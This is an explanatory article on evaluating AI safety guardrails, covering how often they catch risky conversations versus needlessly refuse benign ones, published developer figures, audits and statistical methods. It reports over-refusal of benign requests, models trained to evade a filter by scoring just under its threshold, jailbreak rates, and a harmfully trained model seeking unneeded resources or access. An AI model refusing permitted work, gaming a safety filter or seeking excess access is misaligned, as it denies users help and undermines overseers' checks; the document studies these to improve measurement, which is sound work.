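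Similar guardrails seem to make similar judgements. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) compared three filters on attempts to get help with weapons from Anthropic's models. Two were language models trained as classifiers, and the third was a *linear probe*, a simple formula applied to the protected model's internal state. The two classifiers' scores correlated more closely with each other than the larger classifier's did with the probe's. Pairing the larger classifier with the probe also stopped more attacks than pairing the two classifiers. The test measured missed attacks, so it's less clear how much similar guardrails' false alarms overlap.

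One guardrail can also change the error rate of another. Ball and Haupt (2026), in *Don't Walk the Line*, consider developers who train a model to avoid having its replies blocked by a filter. They argue that the model learns to write replies that score just under the filter's threshold, where the filter is least reliable. More harmful replies then get through, and the filter blocks more harmless ones. Their remedy is to reward the model for staying away from the threshold:

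reward = usefulness + |t − 0.5|

Here t is the filter's score and 0.5 is the threshold. The second term rewards a clearly unsafe reply as much as a clearly safe one, because the filter will catch the unsafe one. With Qwen 2.5 7B, this training lowered the average harmfulness score from 0.19 to 0.04 and left helpfulness almost unchanged. But when Ball and Haupt trained the smallest model (0.5 billion parameters) on the second term alone, its helpfulness score on harmless requests fell from 3.14 to 1.24. Their main experiments compare the trained models with the originals, not with models trained to avoid the filter, so they are better evidence that this training works than that training to avoid the filter causes problems. Still, the pharmacy should measure preservation with all its guardrails switched on instead of multiplying the separate figures.

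### What developers publish

Anthropic has published both numbers for filters that block help with weapons, first in *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) and then in Cunningham and colleagues' paper on the successor. Its post on user well-being, which covers how Claude 4.5 models handle suicide and self-harm, also gives both. OpenAI's 2025 post covers signs of crisis and emotional dependence. Its *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes *safety summaries*, short notes about earlier signs of danger that the model can use in later conversations.

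| | Date | Triggering side | Neutral side |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharma and colleagues | January 2025 | Over 95% of new jailbreak attempts blocked, 14% without the filters | Refusals up by 0.38 percentage points on 5,000 random conversations |
| OpenAI | October 2025 | 91% to 97% compliance on three sets of over 1,000 hard conversations | No figure |
| Anthropic, well-being post | Covers the Claude 4.5 models | 98.6% to 99.3% appropriate replies to single requests with clear risk | 0% to 0.075% of benign test requests refused |
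| Cunningham and colleagues | January 2026 | One serious jailbreak in about 198,000 attempts | 0.05% of queries flagged in a month of real traffic |
| OpenAI | May 2026 | Safe replies up by 16% to 52% in hard cases | "No meaningful user preference" in everyday chats |

Cunningham and colleagues compare their 0.05% with the earlier 0.38%, but the first is a rate per query and the second a rate per conversation. If each conversation contained ten queries and flags were independent, a 0.05% rate per query would flag about 0.5% of conversations. They also tested their own version of the older design on production queries, and it refused 0.073%. The new system's rate is about a third lower than that, a much smaller reduction than the drop from 0.38% suggests. Two intermediate designs refused even fewer queries, at 0.038% and 0.036%. The final system's clearest advantages are that it costs far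 less to run and that attackers found fewer serious ways around it.

A low average refusal rate can also hide heavy losses for a small group. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that false alarms rose more noticeably on questions about chemistry. Cunningham and colleagues set their filters to refuse the same share of ordinary chats, and found that the probe flagged more benign scientific requests than the classifiers did. An outside benchmark, *RefusalBench* (2026), reports that GPT-5.5 refused 57.9% of benign biology prompts and 51.9% of borderline ones. If one real prompt in 1,000 were like these benign ones, the refusals would add only about 0.06 percentage points to the overall rate. Partial compliance adds to the loss. Across all the models and risk levels in the benchmark, 30.2% of replies were refusals and another 15.8% complied only partly. These figures have no baseline, so they don't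 show how much of the loss comes from any one guardrail.

OpenAI's October 2025 figures have a different gap, because they don't include a number for neutral replies. A model that answered everybody with a crisis helpline might therefore look excellent. OpenAI also chose the test conversations because they were likely to go wrong, and cautions that the error rates aren't typical of real traffic. In *GPT 5.5*, a commentary on a later model, thezvi objects that OpenAI's mental-health measures only show whether a reply broke the policy, when the important question is whether it helped or harmed the user.

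OpenAI's test of the safety summaries was better because it compared everyday replies with and without them. However, gains on some replies and losses on others can cancel out in an average preference.

Anthropic's post has a similar problem in its results for longer conversations, where Opus 4.5 responded appropriately in 86% of scenarios and Sonnet 4.5 in 78%. The tests cover both refusing too much and sharing too much, so the combined scores don't show which failure was more common.

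The system cards published with new models vary in detail. Anthropic's August 2025 card for Claude Opus 4.1 gives a 98.76% rate of harmless responses to prohibited requests and a 0.08% refusal rate on benign ones, with a margin of 0.09 points. Its July 2026 card for Claude Opus 5 describes the refusal rate on benign requests as among the lowest of any recent model. Anthropic also found that the claude.ai system prompt improved the handling of harmful requests compared with the model alone. This comparison tests a guardrail directly, and repeating it on benign requests would show whether the prompt also leads the model to refuse more of them.

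In its safety overview of GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, OpenAI claims a "Pareto improvement" over GPT-5.6 Sol, meaning that Astra is at least as good at both handling unsafe requests and avoiding needless refusals, and better at at least one. The claim compares two different models, so it doesn't isolate the effect of any guardrail. Anthropic's newest models, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, could allow a cleaner comparison because, according to their *System Card* (2026), they are one model released with two levels of safeguards. Sending both the same benign biology questions would show fairly directly what the extra safeguards change.

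### Checking simulated tests against 20,000 real conversations

Stamatis and colleagues argue that written test prompts don't capture how people in distress talk, and that developers should audit real conversations too. Four of the six researchers work for the company that makes Ash, the product they audited. The team ran Ash and six general-purpose models through four published test sets, then examined 20,000 randomly selected conversations from Ash users who had agreed to share their data.

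Two of the test sets were too easy to separate the models, which all scored close to 100%. On a third, with prompts about suicide, eating disorders and drugs, Ash gave potentially harmful replies 6.2% of the time, while the other models did so 18% to 52% of the time.

The fourth set is more relevant to preservation. It measures how often a model directly answers 30 questions about suicide that clinicians had sorted by risk. Ash never directly answered the high-risk questions, but it directly answered only 5% of the very-low-risk questions, while three versions of GPT-5 directly answered all of those. A question about how many people die by suicide each year would be a near neutral in a guardrail test. Stamatis and colleagues acknowledge that Ash's reticence could be sensible caution or indiscriminate avoidance.

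In deployment, Ash's chat model can point users to a crisis line, and a separate classifier can display a banner with the same information. The judge read each conversation four times, and clinicians reviewed the ones that it flagged but the classifier had missed. The researchers required one flag for conversations from September 2025, but three for those from December because the clinicians couldn't keep up with the reviews.

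The clinicians confirmed 80 cases that the classifier had missed. The chat model had provided crisis resources in 77 of them, and the other three involved self-harm. The study reports this as a failure rate of 0.38%, or 3 out of 800, but the 800 include 264 conversations in which the clinicians found no such risk. Among the 80 confirmed cases, the chat model's failure rate was 3.8%.

The reassuring figure from the random sample of 600 has a similar weakness. The chat model provided crisis resources in all six cases, but six are too few to establish high adherence. Stamatis and colleagues conclude that both layers fail in at most about 0.5% of *all* conversations. But only 1% of conversations in the sample contained a case, so a failure rate of 0.5% would mean that half of the users at risk got no help.

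The audit found language that a test writer would be unlikely to invent. One user had set up a private code in which shapes and colours stood for self-harm and the strength of the urge. When later messages used only the code, the classifier didn't flag them, but the chat model understood and offered crisis resources. This supports using real conversations as a source of triggers. It doesn't show that the simulated tests ranked the models wrongly, since the researchers audited only Ash, and the test sets used its chat model without the classifier.

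The audit focused on missed cases and didn't count needless banners, but its figures allow a rough guess. If prevalence was between 1.0% and 1.6%, the 20,000 conversations contained 200 to 320 cases. The classifier missed 80 of them, so it would have caught 120 to 240. It detected 456 of the conversations that the judge flagged, which means between a quarter and a half of those detections would be correct. The guess rests on only six cases in the random sample, so the true share could easily lie outside that range.

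### Trying a guardrail on live traffic

In a silent trial, or *shadow deployment*, the guardrail processes real conversations and records what it would have done, while users still get the baseline's replies. Cunningham and colleagues ran their final system this way on traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026. The probe checked all the traffic and passed about 5.5% of it to the more compute-intensive classifier.

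Silent trials suit filters, because recording a verdict takes little extra work. If the guardrail is a line in the system prompt, the pharmacy has to generate a second, hidden reply to each message. This method also works less well later in a conversation, because the customer is responding to the baseline's replies and nobody knows what she would have written after a referral. Silent trials also let the pharmacy test several guardrails on the same conversations. To find out which of two filters fires more accurately, reviewers only need to label the conversations where the filters disagree.

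A randomised trial shows what customers do after a reply. The pharmacy randomly assigns each customer to one version and compares how often people in each group ask again, phone the shop or give up. It should assign whole customers, not single messages, because otherwise someone who repeats a question after a referral might get the other version. However, each conversation gets replies from only one version, so the judge can't compare versions side by side. Triggers are also scarce. At a prevalence of 1%, a group of 5,000 conversations contains about 50 triggering ones.

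If one group had no guardrail, about 40 of its 50 triggering conversations would end with the assistant ruling on a combination. The pharmacy may find this risk unacceptable and randomise between the strict and selective guardrails instead. It can use a silent trial to measure how each differs from the baseline.

Reviewing appeals takes the least preparation. The pharmacy adds a button labeled "This didn't answer my question", and when a customer clicks it, staff check whether the guardrail fired wrongly. The complaints are a good source of near neutrals that nobody thought to write. Anthropic uses feedback similarly by having new models continue troubled conversations that users had shared with it. Opus 4.5 responded appropriately in 91% of these and Sonnet 4.5 in 73%.

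But the share of appeals that staff uphold doesn't measure preservation, because only customers who got a referral have anything to appeal. At 1% prevalence, if all of these customers were equally likely to appeal, staff would uphold 54% of the appeals against the selective guardrail, even though it preserves 99% of neutral replies. Appeals also reveal few misses, since a customer who wanted a "yes" and got one has no reason to complain. The user left positive feedback in one of the three conversations where Ash failed to provide crisis resources.

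## How certain are the two numbers, and how can they mislead?

The pharmacy tested its guardrails on 600 conversations, and a different 600 would have given somewhat different scores. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) treats the questions in a test as a random sample from a much larger pool. The test score is then an estimate of the score on the whole pool, and a 95% interval indicates how far off that estimate might be. If many testers each drew their own sample and calculated such an interval, about 95% of the intervals would contain the score on the whole pool.

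For a share p measured on n conversations, the simplest interval is

p ± 1.96 · √(p(1 − p) / n)

The square root is the *standard error*, the typical size of the chance error. For the strict guardrail's adherence, this gives 93.3% to 98.7%. The formula works poorly for small samples and for shares near 0% or 100%. If a guardrail adhered in all 200 conversations, the result would be 100% ± 0, as though no doubt remained. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don’t Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, advise against intervals of this kind for tests with fewer than a few hundred data points. The Wilson interval, which Chen used for the accuracy of the compliance filter, copes better:

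(p + z²/2n ± z · √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96

For 200 out of 200, it gives 98.1% to 100%.

The preservation figures need a wider margin of error because the noise floor is also an estimate. The margin is 1.96 · √(p₁(1 − p₁)/n + p₂(1 − p₂)/n), where p₁ is the share of replies that differ under the guardrail and p₂ is the noise floor.

| | Adherence, with 95% interval | Neutral replies changed, above the noise floor |
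|---|---|---|
| Strict guardrail | 96% (92.3% to 98.0%) | 10 points, give or take 4.3 |
| Selective guardrail | 85% (79.4% to 89.3%) | 1 point, give or take 3.4 |

The strict guardrail certainly changes neutral replies, but the selective one's effect on them is indistinguishable from zero. This uncertainty also affects the choice between them. At a prevalence of 1%, the strict guardrail was better than no guardrail if preventing one ruling was worth more than 13 ordinary answers. Given the margin of error on its neutral replies, the break-even point could be anywhere from 7 to 19.

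An effect too small to detect may still matter. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, tests whether further training has changed a model's behaviour, and reports two figures whenever he finds no change. The first is the smallest change that the test would detect 80% of the time, which is 2.8 standard errors. For the selective guardrail, this is 4.9 points, and detecting a 1-point change as reliably would take about 9,500 neutral conversations instead of 400. The second is the smallest range centred on zero that contains the whole 90% interval. For the selective guardrail, this range is 3.9 points either way, so the pharmacy can claim that the guardrail changes at most about 4% of neutral replies, but not that it changes none.

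When a test finds no failures, the *rule of three* gives a quick upper limit on the failure rate. If the true rate is r, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent trials is (1 − r)ⁿ. This falls to 5% when r is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. No failures in 300 trials therefore gives an upper limit of about 1% with 95% confidence, and a limit of 0.1% requires 3,000 trials without a failure. If the test finds any failures, the Wilson interval can replace the rule. For Chen's filter, which flagged one of 238 harmless prompts, the interval runs from 0.1% to 2.3%.

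### Conversations that aren't independent

The margins so far treat all runs as independent, but both guardrails replied to the same conversations. A hard question tends to be hard for both, so part of the chance error cancels when the pharmacy compares them conversation by conversation. McNemar's test does this using only the conversations where the results differ. If the strict guardrail alone adheres in b conversations and the selective one alone in c, the test calculates

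(b − c)² / (b + c)

If the guardrails were equally good, a result above 3.84 would occur less than 5% of the time. The strict guardrail missed 8 triggering conversations and the selective one missed 30. If all 8 are among the 30, then b is 22, c is 0 and the result is 22. If none are, b is 30, c is 8 and the result is 12.7. Both results are above 3.84, so the strict guardrail's lead in adherence is unlikely to be due to chance. That lead is 11 points, with a margin of error of 4.3 points in the first case and 5.8 in the second, compared with 5.6 if the runs were independent.

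Comparing the replies conversation by conversation doesn't show that the selective guardrail's 1-point difference is more than chance. Its replies differed from the baseline's first run in 28 neutral conversations, and the baseline's second run differed from the first in 24. Some of these are probably the same conversations, since an unusual first reply would differ from both. If 12 are the same, the margin of error shrinks from 3.4 points to 2.6, which is still larger than the difference. If all 24 are, there are 4 conversations where only the guardrail's reply differed and none where only the second run's did, but four coin tosses all land on the same side one time in eight.

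If many pairs are tested, about one comparison in 20 will pass a 5% test by chance, even when there are no real differences. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, Young (2025) compared ten guard models, which makes 45 pairs, and divided the 5% threshold by 45. The pharmacy should similarly lower its threshold if it looks for weak spots by language, urgency and position of the trigger.

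Clustering usually widens the margins. Suppose the 200 triggering conversations come from 50 source questions, each in four versions: plain, misspelled, indirect and Polish. A guardrail that misses one version will often miss the others. With m versions per question and a correlation of ρ between their results,

effective number of conversations = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

If ρ is 0.5, the 200 conversations count as only 80 independent ones. The strict guardrail's interval widens to 89.2% to 98.6%, and the selective one's to 75.6% to 91.2%. These intervals overlap, but the difference between the guardrails is 11 points, give or take 8.9, so it is still distinguishable from zero.

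Clustering can greatly increase the uncertainty. On a reading test with 9,622 questions about only 588 passages, Miller found that the standard error tripled once he allowed for clustering. On maths problems translated into several languages, it nearly doubled. PatchBench has 500 harmless prompts per model, but they are grouped in tens around only 50 harmful ones. Conditional steering scored 70.8% preservation on Llama 3.1 8B, with a margin of error of 4 points if all 500 prompts are independent and nearly 13 if the ten prompts in each group always give the same result.

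A *bootstrap* avoids estimating ρ. The pharmacy draws 50 source questions at random, allowing repeats, keeps all the versions of each, and recalculates adherence. It repeats this 10,000 times and takes the middle 95% of the results as the interval. Kaplan, whose test contains six versions of most questions, used this method and checked it by comparing 40 models with themselves. On one set of questions, the interval excluded zero in 2 of the 40 comparisons, which is the 5% expected by chance. He also found that the same unmodified model's score could differ by up to about 3 points between servers, so the pharmacy should run the baseline and the guardrails on the same server.

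Running each conversation several times reduces only the part of the error that comes from the model's randomness. In an example where the questions' pass rates are spread evenly from 0% to 100%, Miller calculates that a second run cuts the variance (the square of the standard error) by a third, and that more runs can cut it by two-thirds at most. He also advises against turning down the model's randomness to get steadier scores, because that changes the behaviour under test.

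### Correcting for the judge's mistakes

Testing more conversations doesn't correct the errors of a judge that keeps making the same mistakes. Canesse and colleagues checked the classifier that PatchBench uses as its judge by having three people label 202 replies and taking the majority label for each.

| | Classifier: refusal | Classifier: not a refusal |
|---|---|---|
| People: refusal (78) | 67 | 11 |
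| People: not a refusal (124) | 4 | 120 |

The classifier caught a share s = 67/78 = 85.9% of the refusals and wrongly flagged a share f = 4/124 = 3.2% of the other replies. If the true refusal rate is r, the classifier will report

observed rate = s·r + f·(1 − r)

Solving for r gives the Rogan–Gladen correction, the same formula that corrected the estimates of prevalence:

r = (observed rate − f) / (s − f)

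Suppose the classifier labels 5% of an assistant's replies to benign prompts as refusals. The corrected rate is (0.05 − 0.032) / (0.859 − 0.032) = 2.1%. Out of 1,000 replies, about 21 would be refusals. The classifier would catch 18 of them and wrongly label 32 of the other 979 replies as refusals.

With these error rates, the classifier overcounts refusals whenever the true refusal rate is below about 19%, so a preservation score above about 81% would be too low. Canesse and colleagues conclude from their check that the classifier slightly undercounts refusals and so makes preservation look better, but this is true only when refusals are more common than that.

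The corrected 2.1% is itself very uncertain, because it depends on four mistakes in 124 replies. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, include this uncertainty in the standard error:

√( o(1 − o)/n + (1 − r)²·f(1 − f)/m₀ + r²·s(1 − s)/m₁ ) / (s − f)

Here o is the observed rate on n replies, m₀ is the number of human-labelled replies that aren't refusals, and m₁ is the number that are. With their adjustments for small samples, an observed 5% on 500 prompts gives an interval from 0% to 6.3%. Most of that width comes from the m₀ term. Under their rule for dividing the labelling work, there would be about nine times as many non-refusals as refusals here, but the PatchBench check had fewer than twice as many.

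The correction fails if s is no larger than f, since the judge is then no better than guessing. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) lists s > f among the method's assumptions. When s is only slightly larger than f, dividing by the small difference magnifies every error.

The correction also fails when the judge's error rates on the test differ from those in the checked sample. PatchBench's results suggest that this happens. The classifier labelled between 0.8% and 2.9% of the unsteered models' replies to harmless prompts as refusals. This is below its 3.2% false-alarm rate, so all the corrected rates would be negative. The classifier probably makes fewer false alarms on those replies than it did in the checked sample, which mixed models, steering methods and kinds of prompt. That makes it harder to accept Canesse and colleagues' claim that the classifier's bias is the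 same for every method.

Comparing two versions of an assistant is fairly safe if the error rates are the same for both. The false alarms cancel, and the observed difference is s − f times the true one. With the classifier's error rates, a true difference of 12 points would appear as 10. But if the judge misclassified added warnings as refusals, its false-alarm rate could be 3% on the baseline's replies and 8% on the guardrail's, and the guardrail would appear to cause refusals that never happened.

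*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) gives an example using biology questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam. Gemma 3 12B was actually 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B, but the judge, Mistral Large, scored it 12.7 points lower. Applying the same correction to both models increased the error, putting Gemma 33 points behind, with an interval from 19 to 49 points behind. The judge was much worse at marking Gemma's answers, with s − f at 0.09 compared with 0.38 for Qwen's. Correcting each model separately gave an interval that included the true difference but ran from 64 points behind to 53 ahead.

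So the pharmacy should have people label replies from the baseline and from each guardrail, and publish s and f for each next to the raw and corrected scores. It can then use a bootstrap to account for both judge error and clustering, as *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) does in a study of peer reviews. Each round of that bootstrap resamples the study's 82 papers, redraws the judge's error rates within their uncertainty, and applies the correction again.

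### High scores that don't last

Choosing the best of several versions inflates its score. Suppose the pharmacy tries ten wordings of its rule, all with a true adherence of 85%. If their chance errors are independent, the best of the ten will score about 89% on average. Kaplan may have seen the same effect. In a first run over seven kinds of behaviour, harmful training made a model about 18 points less likely to turn down resources or access that it didn't need. He selected this behaviour because it had changed so clearly, and when he wrote new questions for it, the drop was 12 points. The pharmacy's locked-away conversations protect against this inflation, but the pharmacy should also report how many versions it tried.

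Public test prompts can also make a guardrail look better than it is, because its developers may have trained it on them. Young tested ten guard models on prompts from public collections and on 145 new ones, and all ten were less accurate on the new ones, some slightly and others severely. He suspects that training on the public prompts is partly responsible. But only 10 of the new prompts were benign, while the public ones included hundreds of ordinary conversations. A lenient guard model would judge nearly all of those conversations correctly and most of the new prompts incorrectly, even if it had never seen either set. The new attacks also differed in kind, and included requests posing as corporate or academic work. A fairer test would reword the public prompts, keeping their meaning and the mix of harmful and benign prompts the same, then compare adherence and preservation separately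 between the two versions. The pharmacy's own test set will stay useful longer if the pharmacy never publishes it.

Easy neutral questions raise the preservation score, even if nobody intends it. The pharmacy can check for this by testing a crude filter that sends every customer who names a medicine to a pharmacist. If that filter also scores 99% on preservation, the neutral half contains too few questions like the one about warfarin and milk, and the selective guardrail's 99% is little evidence that it is selective.

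The hardest problem to notice is a judge that shares the guardrail's blind spots. If both run on the same model, and that model fails to identify Nurofen as ibuprofen, the guardrail won't fire when a customer asks about Nurofen and warfarin, and the judge may not flag "yes, that's fine" as breaking the rule. Kaplan argues that a judge's blind spots mostly cancel when it compares a model before and after a change, unless the change falls entirely within them. That exception becomes quite likely when the judge and guardrail share a model. PatchBench has a related weakness because the classifier that scores its results also helped select its harmful prompts, so any harmful answer it missed never became a test case.

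A judge from another family of models helps, but companies and researchers don't always define a family strictly. Kaplan says his main judge, Llama 3.3 70B, comes from a different family than the two models he tested, although one of them is Llama 3.1 8B. He also used judges from two other developers. The pharmacy should have people read a random sample of the replies that the judge passed, since they would never find a miss by reading only the flagged ones. It can also plant known faults among the replies, such as 20 wrong rulings with unusual brand names, and count how many the judge finds.

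A test also covers only the settings in which it is run. Kaplan trained Qwen3.5-9B on medical advice, three-quarters of which was subtly harmful, and compared it with the same model trained on correct advice. When the models reasoned before answering, he detected no difference in how often they turned down resources or access they didn't need. With reasoning switched off, the model trained on the harmful mix turned them down 30 points less often. Companies often shorten or disable reasoning to save time and money. If the pharmacy might do this at busy hours, it needs to run both halves of its test in each mode.
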